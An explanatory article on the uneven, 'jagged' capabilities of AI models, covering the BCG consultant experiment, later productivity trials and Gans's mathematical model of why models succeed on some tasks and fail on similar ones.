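# The jagged frontier: why AI systems excel at some tasks and fail at similar ones

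## What uneven or "jagged" capability means

AI models can match or beat experts at some tasks and still fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found by working with the company's model Claude. Six weeks earlier, Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) had shown that three leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, answered on all three attempts that a library shelf with visible gaps had no room for two more books.

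The proof is stronger evidence than the shelf picture. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The shelf is a single picture that Elorian, the company that built the test with Scale AI, chose to display. But people still did much better on the whole test of 522 questions about photographs and video clips, passing 93.1% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

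Jaggedness is unevenness in a model's performance across tasks, relative to how hard people find them. The jagged frontier is the irregular boundary between the tasks AI does well and the tasks it does badly. Toner's talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* explains it with a diagram in which a dashed line joins tasks that seem about equally hard to people. The frontier weaves back and forth across that line, so models do some of these tasks very easily, barely manage others and cannot do the rest.

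### Three things the word covers

Writers use "jagged" for at least three kinds of unevenness, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The broadest kind of unevenness is a gap between whole domains, such as mathematics and vision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives two often-repeated results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. These results come from different models, so they describe the field as a whole and do not establish that any one model is both strong at mathematics and weak at reading clocks. Establishing that would require giving the same model both tests.

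Jaggedness can also mean uneven performance on similar tasks within one domain. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with five other general-purpose systems on 55 vision tests. General-purpose systems did increasingly well on tasks that required interpreting a picture or reasoning about the objects in it. Larger gaps remained on tasks that required precise geometry, faithful reconstruction or consistency over time, although a layperson might call all of these tasks "seeing".

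AI capability is also uneven within mathematics. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) took up the question in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.) The mathematician Timothy Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models beat all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that work so fast would then have produced many more results. He had no crisp rule for which problems suit them, and he expected his assessment to date quickly. The Riemann hypothesis was solved three months later, which shows that the models' best performance has improved a good deal but does not settle whether they have also improved in the rest of mathematics.

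In its narrowest sense, jagged capability means that a system performs unevenly on the same task when the wording changes. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 regardless of their size. All the models tested did substantially worse on problems with such details than on the original versions.

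A newer test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), includes rewording in its design. Its 544 elementary prompts come in families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when the scoring required consistent success across a family. The designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the percentages apply to a filtered set, not to everyday easy questions. The families also mix different kinds of unevenness, because a new layout creates a similar task, while new wording leaves the task unchanged. A model can be inconsistent even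 without rewording, giving different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

### Uneven compared with what

A model's capability is jagged when its successes do not follow a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Scores alone cannot show this, because a model that gets 95% on one test and 50% on another may have taken an easy test and a hard one. Tasks are nearly always ranked by how difficult humans find them, which is why Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept".

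Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each starting board and its solution as a string of symbols, used a solving program to generate a million such strings from random boards, and trained the model to predict the next symbol, and thus the next move. The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 random boards that were not in its training data. But on a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board already in order, where the right response was to stop. The model gave its first wrong moves in these cases a probability above 97%.

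Bhatia's model did well on boards that were common in its training data and badly on rare ones. Boards near the solution are rare. The puzzle has about ten trillion possible arrangements, and only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution. For a person, a board one move from the solution is the easiest there is, so the results look jagged when boards are ranked by human difficulty, but orderly when they are ranked by how common they are in the training data. The model was trained on only one game, so it illustrates the concept better than it explains the failures of a commercial chatbot.

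No person is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues use groups of people as the reference, though they accept that a group's abilities are uneven too. They define a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if it is worse than people by the same margin at every task, or better by the same margin. Jaggedness is therefore separate from the level of ability, and a model can improve at every task without becoming any less jagged.

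It also matters which people a model is compared with. A model may beat the average adult at programming and lose to a professional, so the same score can count as a strength or a weakness. Taking the list of abilities from human psychology is also risky, because the list may leave out skills that models have and people lack. Morris and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal to borrow categories from the study of human cognition.

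The human ordering is worth keeping mainly because people rely on it to guess what a model can do. Among humans, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, so we expect a colleague who can follow a research proof to be able to compare two decimals. The same inference is unreliable for AI. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that his car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They advised walking, which would have left the car behind. A pocket calculator's abilities are far more uneven than any chatbot's, but its gaps surprise no one because nobody expects it to do an accountant's job.

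### Where the idea came from

People noticed this unevenness long before it was called jagged. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception, so a machine could surpass people at some tasks and struggle with seemingly basic ones. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The library shelf and the clocks fit it well, but other cases do not. Morris and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, did well on complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Arithmetic doesn't require perception, and ordinary computers had done it for decades. Moravec's paradox predicts that perception will be harder for machines than reasoning, while the idea of a jagged frontier predicts only that capability will be uneven, not where the weaknesses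 will be.

The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues found that whether AI could do a task for the consultants did not follow how hard the task seemed to people. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to a social media post on 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy used it for the strange fact that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes after the post, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged possibly having seen the phrase before. O'Toole concludes that the study probably inspired the coinage.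 Karpathy's phrase applies "jagged" to the model's intelligence rather than to the boundary between tasks AI can and cannot do.

The label kept spreading, and by 2025 a variant was in use, "artificial jagged intelligence" (AJI), which TechRounder's *From Genius to Gaffe* credits to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The phrase plays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick described Anthropic's newest model as "almost" AGI and argued that the remaining jaggedness was no longer a matter of simple errors. When asked to rebuild a famously hard literature course as a website, the model first produced a version that was accurate but joyless, and it did not identify the problem until Mollick complained.

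That seems to conflict with two tests from the same autumn, in which leading models made dozens of simple errors. Part of the conflict comes from subject matter. Mollick's trials mostly covered writing, research and code, whereas 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded were failures of visual perception. The rest comes from selection, because both tests were designed to find weak spots.

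### How developers train and test models

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The model receives a passage with the next word missing and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the actual next word becomes more probable. Pretraining repeats this process over vast amounts of text. In Mitchell's example, the passage says that a professor gave a student a lower grade than he "...", and the model should rate "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as very unlikely.

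In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further by imitating example answers, such as well-conducted conversations or correctly followed instructions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored higher.

Much depends on where the reward comes from. A program can score a sum, which is right or wrong, or a piece of software, which passes or fails its tests. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward, and the training method RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. No program can check whether an essay is moving or a business strategy is wise. Toner's everyday example is a parent planning a child's summer camps, which takes no great intellect but offers no obvious signal to train on. For such tasks, developers can ask people to choose between answers,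 then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as those people would.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One popular example, GSM8K, consists of more than eight thousand school-level word problems. If a benchmark's questions, or close copies, appear in a model's training data, a peak in the model's scores may reflect memory more than skill. Mitchell notes that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, did exceptionally well on programming problems from before its training data ended and much worse on later ones.

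A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors say they wrote a harder exam because popular tests were saturated, with models already scoring above 90%. Saturation also hides unevenness. A model may be much better at one task than another, but if neither test has questions hard enough to show the difference, it looks equally good at both.

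A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. It gives raw scores a reference point. For example, the 50.1% score on ClockBench means little without the human baseline of 90.1%.

The causes of this unevenness remain in dispute, including the role of reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues conjecture that RLVR and supervised fine-tuning may make models more jagged by driving them towards specific goals, and that more or different pretraining data may make them more even. They did not test this. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have gone. Whether models have become more or less uneven also depends on how one measures unevenness, because tests saturate and the human baseline changes with the people chosen.

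## The consultant experiment that named the jagged frontier

The experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" found that using AI improved management consultants' work on one set of tasks and worsened it on another. The researchers ran it in the first half of 2023 and released a working paper that September. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in Organization Science in March 2026. It reports a smaller gain in quality than the working paper did, and includes new checks and a franker account of the study's limits.

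### How the experiment worked

The subjects were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to one of three groups. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, the best model available at the time, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well.

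Each consultant took part in only one of the experiment's two arms. In one arm, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 90 minutes for 18 tasks, which tested creativity, analysis, writing and persuasion. The tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspirational memo to employees. The researchers had tried the tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could give useful answers to simple prompts.

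In the other arm, 373 consultants had up to an hour to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the meaning of the figures, so anyone who relied on the spreadsheet alone would pick the wrong brand. BCG uses cases like this in job interviews. The researchers adapted one over several rounds until GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the notes.

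Performance could affect the consultants' pay. Those who made an honest effort earned a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost it, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report these averages for the three groups:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
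| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Consultants doing the shoe tasks had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured how long they took to reach the last task, a long outline for a business article. These times need a little care to interpret because consultants gained nothing by reaching that task early.

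### Why the quality gain fell from 40% to 32%

Ten business-school students graded the shoe tasks, with three of them scoring each answer. GPT-4 alone raised the average score by 29.9%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised it by 33.9%. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the average of these two gains, about 32%. Many people still quote a gain of 40%, which comes from Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' 2023 working paper, where the gains were 38% and 42.5%.

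The human grades changed between the two versions. In the working paper, each answer had two graders, some of them from BCG, and the group without AI averaged 4.1. In the published article, each answer had three graders, and the same group averaged 4.38. The gain from AI also shrank, from 1.56 to 1.31 points for GPT-4 alone and from 1.75 to 1.48 with the overview. The smaller gain accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the percentages, and the higher average without AI accounts for the rest. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and its results barely changed, with gains of 16.8% and 18.6% in the working paper and 17.1% and 19% in the article. This suggests that the graders changed and the consultants' answers probably did not. The article does not explain the new grades, but three graders per answer are better than two, so 32% is the figure to use.

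Neither percentage means much by itself. GPT-4 was a lenient grader and gave the unaided answers 7.1 on average. The gains it recorded (1.22 and 1.35 points) were close to the human graders', but they are much smaller as percentages because the starting score was higher. The effect was very large however it is expressed, but a more natural measure is how often AI users beat non-users. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant from the GPT-4 group would have a higher quality score than one from the group without AI about 93% of the time, or 98% for the group that also received the overview.

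Business students may reward fluent prose, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for spelling and grammar mistakes, which left the results almost unchanged. They also recruited students of product and industrial design who had experience with footwear, and did not tell them that some of the ideas came from people using AI. Three of these design students graded all 18 tasks, and the gains were larger than before, at about 36% for GPT-4 alone and 39% with the overview.

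The gains were smaller, at 11.7% and 14%, when four of the design graders scored each shoe idea from the opening task separately, for creativity alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that these graders ignored factors such as whether a shoe would sell. Even so, GPT-4 seems to have improved the complete answers more than the originality of individual ideas. The working paper adds that consultants with AI produced ideas more like one another's, which could be a drawback for a firm that wants a wide range of options.

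Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most from AI. According to Harvard Business School, AI users in the bottom half improved on their own baseline scores by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who score very low or very high on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite pattern among small-business owners in Kenya, where AI advice helped the high performers and hurt the low performers.

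### Wrong answers that read better

On the brand case, 15.5% of consultants without AI made a wrong recommendation, compared with 29.4% of those with GPT-4 alone and 40% of those with both GPT-4 and the overview. Across the two AI groups, the share of correct answers was on average 19 percentage points lower than in the group without AI. Consultants took 18% less time with GPT-4 alone and 30% less with the overview.

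The evidence that training in prompting made people worse is fairly weak. If the training made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two AI groups would still turn up by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The evidence that people did worse with AI than without it is much stronger.

The consultants also had to argue for their recommendation, and AI helped them do this. BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business students rated how coherent and persuasive each answer was, without knowing which brand was correct. GPT-4 alone raised the ratings by 17.9%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised them by 25.1%. AI users scored higher whether their recommendation was right or wrong, although the comparison of wrong answers is less reliable because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong. A manager who judged the reports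 by how well they argued would not have noticed that AI users made more wrong recommendations.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the drop to over-reliance, meaning that the consultants trusted GPT-4 on a question it could not answer. Nobody had to use its output, and most people without it solved the case, so the consultants were capable of finding the clue. The shorter times also fit this explanation. But the researchers randomised access to GPT-4, not how much anyone trusted it, so over-reliance is only a plausible interpretation.

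The working paper reports that, on the shoe tasks, consultants who had seen the overview pasted more of GPT-4's text into their answers, and those who pasted more got better scores. Copying worked well on those tasks, but a consultant who did the same on the brand case would have copied the wrong brand. The consultants had no easy way to tell which situation they were in, a problem that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats mathematically.

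Most AI users still got the brand case right. The working paper describes two styles among those who did. "Centaurs" divided the work between themselves and GPT-4, while "cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout, even within a sentence. The researchers identified these styles by looking at people who had succeeded, so neither is a proven way to succeed.

### How far one case can go

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The researchers built the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail it, and the experiment showed how skilled people perform when their tool is wrong about the question in front of them. A single case chosen for its difficulty to GPT-4 cannot show how often consultants meet such questions in ordinary work. A firm would have little reason to worry if they came up once a year, but if they came up in every project, the harm could outweigh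 the gains on the shoe tasks.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that using only one such task is "an inherent limitation", but argue that a single hard problem can still harm a whole project if people rely too much on AI. They also surveyed 11 senior BCG managers, who confirmed that the skills in both arms matter for hiring and promotion. The survey makes the tasks look realistic but doesn't show how common they are.

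Another problem is that the frontier counts as jagged, rather than merely two-sided, only if the shoe tasks and the brand case seem about equally hard to people. The researchers designed them to be of comparable complexity but had no common measure of difficulty, and an average grade of 4.38 out of 10 on the shoe tasks can't be compared with 84.5% correct on the brand case. The shoe tasks were also open-ended and mostly involved producing text, whereas the brand case had one right answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI helped people more with creating content than with making decisions. A reader could therefore explain the whole result by the difference between those two kinds of work, without an irregular boundary.

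The researchers answer that both kinds of work occur in the same job, so professionals move between them without noticing. That is surely true of consulting, although no consultant in the experiment did both kinds of task. The brand case is better evidence. Within one hour's work, consultants using AI wrote more persuasive reports but reached worse conclusions than those without it, which puts argument inside the frontier and analysis outside it.

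The researchers registered their plan in advance, including the groups, outcomes and main analyses. Registration prevents researchers from choosing whichever comparison looks good afterwards, so it strengthens the results within each arm. But the registered plan did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The frontier is a way to interpret the two results together, and the experiment was not a registered test of it.

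Finally, the experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so every score measured a person's work, with or without AI help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the jagged frontier as the boundary between tasks where AI assistance improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. Most later writers, and the definition in the previous section, use the phrase for the boundary between what AI itself can and cannot do. The two boundaries can differ because a model that fails a task may do no harm if its users notice the failure, and may even help them by completing part of the task.

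These results all concern GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023. They are good evidence about people and about that model, but poor evidence about what AI can do at the end of 2026. A current model might well find the clue in the interview notes, which would move the brand case inside the frontier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect individual tasks to move this way as new models come out. People's tendency to accept a confident, well-written answer may last longer, but testing that will require experiments with newer tools and other kinds of work.

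### Later experiments

Another experiment with consultants came close to testing whether AI harms people on tasks it cannot do by itself. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants who were not data scientists data-science problems that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Consultants with access to ChatGPT and training in using it still scored higher than the control group on three tasks, though lower than data scientists.

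This result fits poorly with the simple version of the frontier, in which AI helps with tasks it can do and harms work on tasks it can't. One likely difference is how well the consultants could have done without help. Most consultants on the brand case would have got it right on their own, so a wrong suggestion could only make their answers worse. A consultant who can't do data science can't do much worse with an imperfect assistant.

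In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They randomly gave some apprentices access to AI and set all of them tasks both within and beyond their training. AI access raised performance on every type of task, by 26 to 31 percentage points on those beyond the training, and the gains tended to be largest where apprentices without AI did worst. The apprentices were in school, not at work, but the tasks came from their occupation.

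*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in after-sales service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The main results were again positive, with an AI assistant making service faster and raising its subjective quality. As in the shoe arm, there were signs that it narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers.

None of these three experiments reproduced the reversal on the brand case. This is less surprising given that only Wiles and colleagues chose tasks because the model failed them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a survey of earlier trials, concluded that ambiguity matters more than complexity for whether AI helps. People gained most consistently on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous ones varied with the user's skill and strategy. The brand case fits this reasonably well, since the arithmetic was easy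 and the hard part was seeing which facts mattered.

#### Help now, harm later

Several newer experiments found both help and harm, but on different measures rather than different tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on work such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but when the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. These were short exercises, and nobody knows whether the effect builds up over months of ordinary use.

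AI may similarly hinder programmers who are learning. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial with 52 developers, AI lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. Brosch and colleagues, however, found no immediate loss of understanding among their apprentices. The result from Wiles and colleagues falls between these two, since their consultants were no better at technical questions after losing access to ChatGPT and so had not acquired the skill it had given them temporarily.

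The results also depend on the user. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either AI or traditional materials. AI raised performance on average, but the effect varied with skill in using it. People who were good at drawing out, filtering and checking its answers gained a great deal, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would benefit.

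*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives a closer view of how this can happen. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, and completed less as a result. With twenty people and no random assignment, the study illustrates over-reliance but does not measure it. Still, the pattern is the same as in the brand case, where the consultants gained speed and polish but made more mistakes.

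#### The developers who thought they were faster

The best-known later trial that found harm involved experienced programmers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

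They did not notice. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts, and these were further off, with expected savings of nearly 40%.

The developers were free not to use AI, so having access to it did not have to slow them down. Someone who knew exactly when AI would help would have used it only then. The slowdown therefore depended on the developers' judgement as well as the quality of the tools. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

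Becker and colleagues found signs that the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. They also suspect that AI performed poorly because the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and relied on unwritten knowledge about how things were done. The trial was too small to establish any of these explanations, but they fit with Wiles and colleagues' finding that consultants gained from AI on work they did not know how to do. Together, the studies suggest that whether a task falls inside the frontier depends on who is doing it.

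This was one overall slowdown, so it does not reproduce the consultants' mixture of gains and losses. It is also out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from well before the current generation. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less. The plausible range was 38% less to 9% more time for the returning group and 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

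The larger difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The tasks most likely to show a big benefit were therefore missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR called the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

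METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a trial is much easier to run because nobody has to give up AI. But it compares one model with another on one task, and cannot detect a case like the brand recommendation, where people would have done better without AI.

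## Why a model can solve one task and fail a similar one

A model usually does better on material that was common in its training data than on material that was rare. Some subjects, languages and ways of asking a question appear much more often than others in internet text, so a model trained on it will have uneven skills. The rewards used later in training can add to this unevenness.

### How training data leaves gaps

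*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares copies of one model that differ only in the web text they were trained on. Each copy had 3.36 billion parameters and was trained on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The copy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, scored 73.7% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. The copy trained on C4, a more general collection, scored 60.8%.

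Both collections contained almost every word in the test, so missing vocabulary can't explain the difference. Word frequency may matter more. The most common words in FineWeb-Edu made up 84% of the test's text, while the most common words in C4 made up 78%. But educational pages may also explain things better, so word frequency is probably only part of the reason.

Gaps can also appear between languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests grammar in many languages using words like "ever", which fits in "nobody ever left" but not in "somebody ever left". The Aya, Llama and Qwen models did better in languages that are common in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Gemma and Apertus models did better overall and did not show this pattern. Their developers report training on a more balanced mix of languages, and about 40% of Apertus's pretraining data is not in English. This suggests developers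 can narrow the gaps by choosing different data, although the model families also differ in other ways.

Some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge come from how the answers are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored models on ARC-Easy by the probability they gave each answer. With one phrasing per answer, a model of about a billion parameters did 2.3 percentage points better in English than in Spanish. With 13 phrasings, the difference fell to 0.5 points.

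Researchers can rarely check explanations like these on the best-known models. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) found differences between an OpenAI model and a Google model in Hausa, which has a large international news media, and Fongbe, which has very little text online. Training data was the most plausible cause, but neither company discloses how much of each language its training data contains.

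More training data does not always help. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) followed a small model as it trained on up to 10 billion tokens of web text. The model never learned some grammatical patterns, and it got better and then worse at one involving words like "himself". More text of the same kind should contain more examples of every pattern, so a shortage of examples can't easily explain the decline.

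### Gans's model of scattered knowledge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans analyzes an AI that has the exact answers to some tasks and has to estimate the rest. He represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The tasks with known answers lie at random along the line, with an average density of λ per unit of length.

Each task's right answer is a number, and the answers trace a Brownian path, a jittery random curve. The difference between two tasks' answers follows a normal distribution whose variance equals the distance between the tasks. Nearby tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the answer can change unpredictably even over a short distance.

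Suppose someone gives the AI a task x that lies between the known points a and b. The AI's best estimate is on the straight line joining the two known answers. The answer at a is a clue with error variance x − a, and the answer at b is an independent clue with error variance b − x. Weighting each clue by its reliability gives an estimate with this variance:

1 / [1/(x − a) + 1/(b − x)] = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

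This is also the expected squared error, called the error from here on. It is zero at either known point and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The AI can therefore be reliable on one task and unreliable on a nearby one, even though it uses the same method for both.

If a gap has length L and a task lies at distance d from a, the error is d(L − d)/L, or d − d²/L. If tasks are equally likely anywhere in the gap, d averages L/2 and d² averages L²/3, so the average error is L/2 − L/3 = L/6, one sixth of the gap's length.

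#### Why users meet the long gaps

Gans illustrates the next step with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The pylons represent the known points, and the spans represent the gaps between them. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span beneath them is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

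This is the inspection paradox. A random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one because the long gap takes up more of the line. The chance is proportional to the gap's length, so the average length of the gap a task falls in is the mean of the squared lengths divided by the mean length. For the bridge, that is 34/5, or 6.8 again.

When known points lie at random with density λ, the average gap between them is 1/λ. The gap around a random task averages 2/λ, twice as much, because the nearest known point on each side is on average 1/λ away. Since the average error is one sixth of the gap, the mean error over random tasks is (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ). Using the ordinary average gap would give only half that error, 1/(6λ).

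#### What more knowledge changes

Doubling λ halves the mean error, from 1/(3λ) to 1/(6λ), but it shrinks all the gaps in the same proportion. At every density, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, and the gap a user encounters is on average twice the mean gap. On the bridge, doubling the number of pylons gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance walked.

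In an extension of the model, Gans lets developers choose where to add knowledge. The table applies the same formulas to each 10 metres of bridge:

| Change to the bridge | Spans (metres) | Average span | Experienced span | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 1.13 |
| Twice as many pylons | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| One more pylon, in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.60 |
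| One more pylon, in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 1.10 |

A single pylon in the middle of the long span helps almost as much as doubling the number of pylons, while one in the short span barely helps. A benchmark with one question for each gap would give the last two bridges the same score, because it would count every gap equally, whatever its length. Developers who trained towards that benchmark would have no reason to work on the largest gaps.

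Letting the AI reason for longer before it answers could also make its performance more even. Gans treats reasoning as an extra, imperfect clue about the task. Suppose this clue has an error variance of 1. It would cut the error in the middle of the 8-metre span from 2 to 0.67, and in the middle of the 2-metre span from 0.5 to 0.33. The error on the harder task would then be twice the error on the easier one, instead of four times. But if reasoning reduced every error by the same percentage, the relative unevenness would not change.

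#### When to rely on the AI

The consultants in the brand case could not tell that their question was beyond GPT-4. Gans calls such people blind users, and assumes that using the AI on a task is worth 1 − error/q, where q is how much error the user can tolerate, and that not using it is worth 0. The value of q is high for a rough draft that is easy to check and low for a legal filing in which a mistake would be expensive.

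A blind user has to judge the AI by its mean error, which is 1/(3λ), so relying on the AI is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A firm that judged by the ordinary average gap would set the threshold at 1/(6λ). If q were between the two thresholds, the firm would adopt an AI that did its workers more harm than good.

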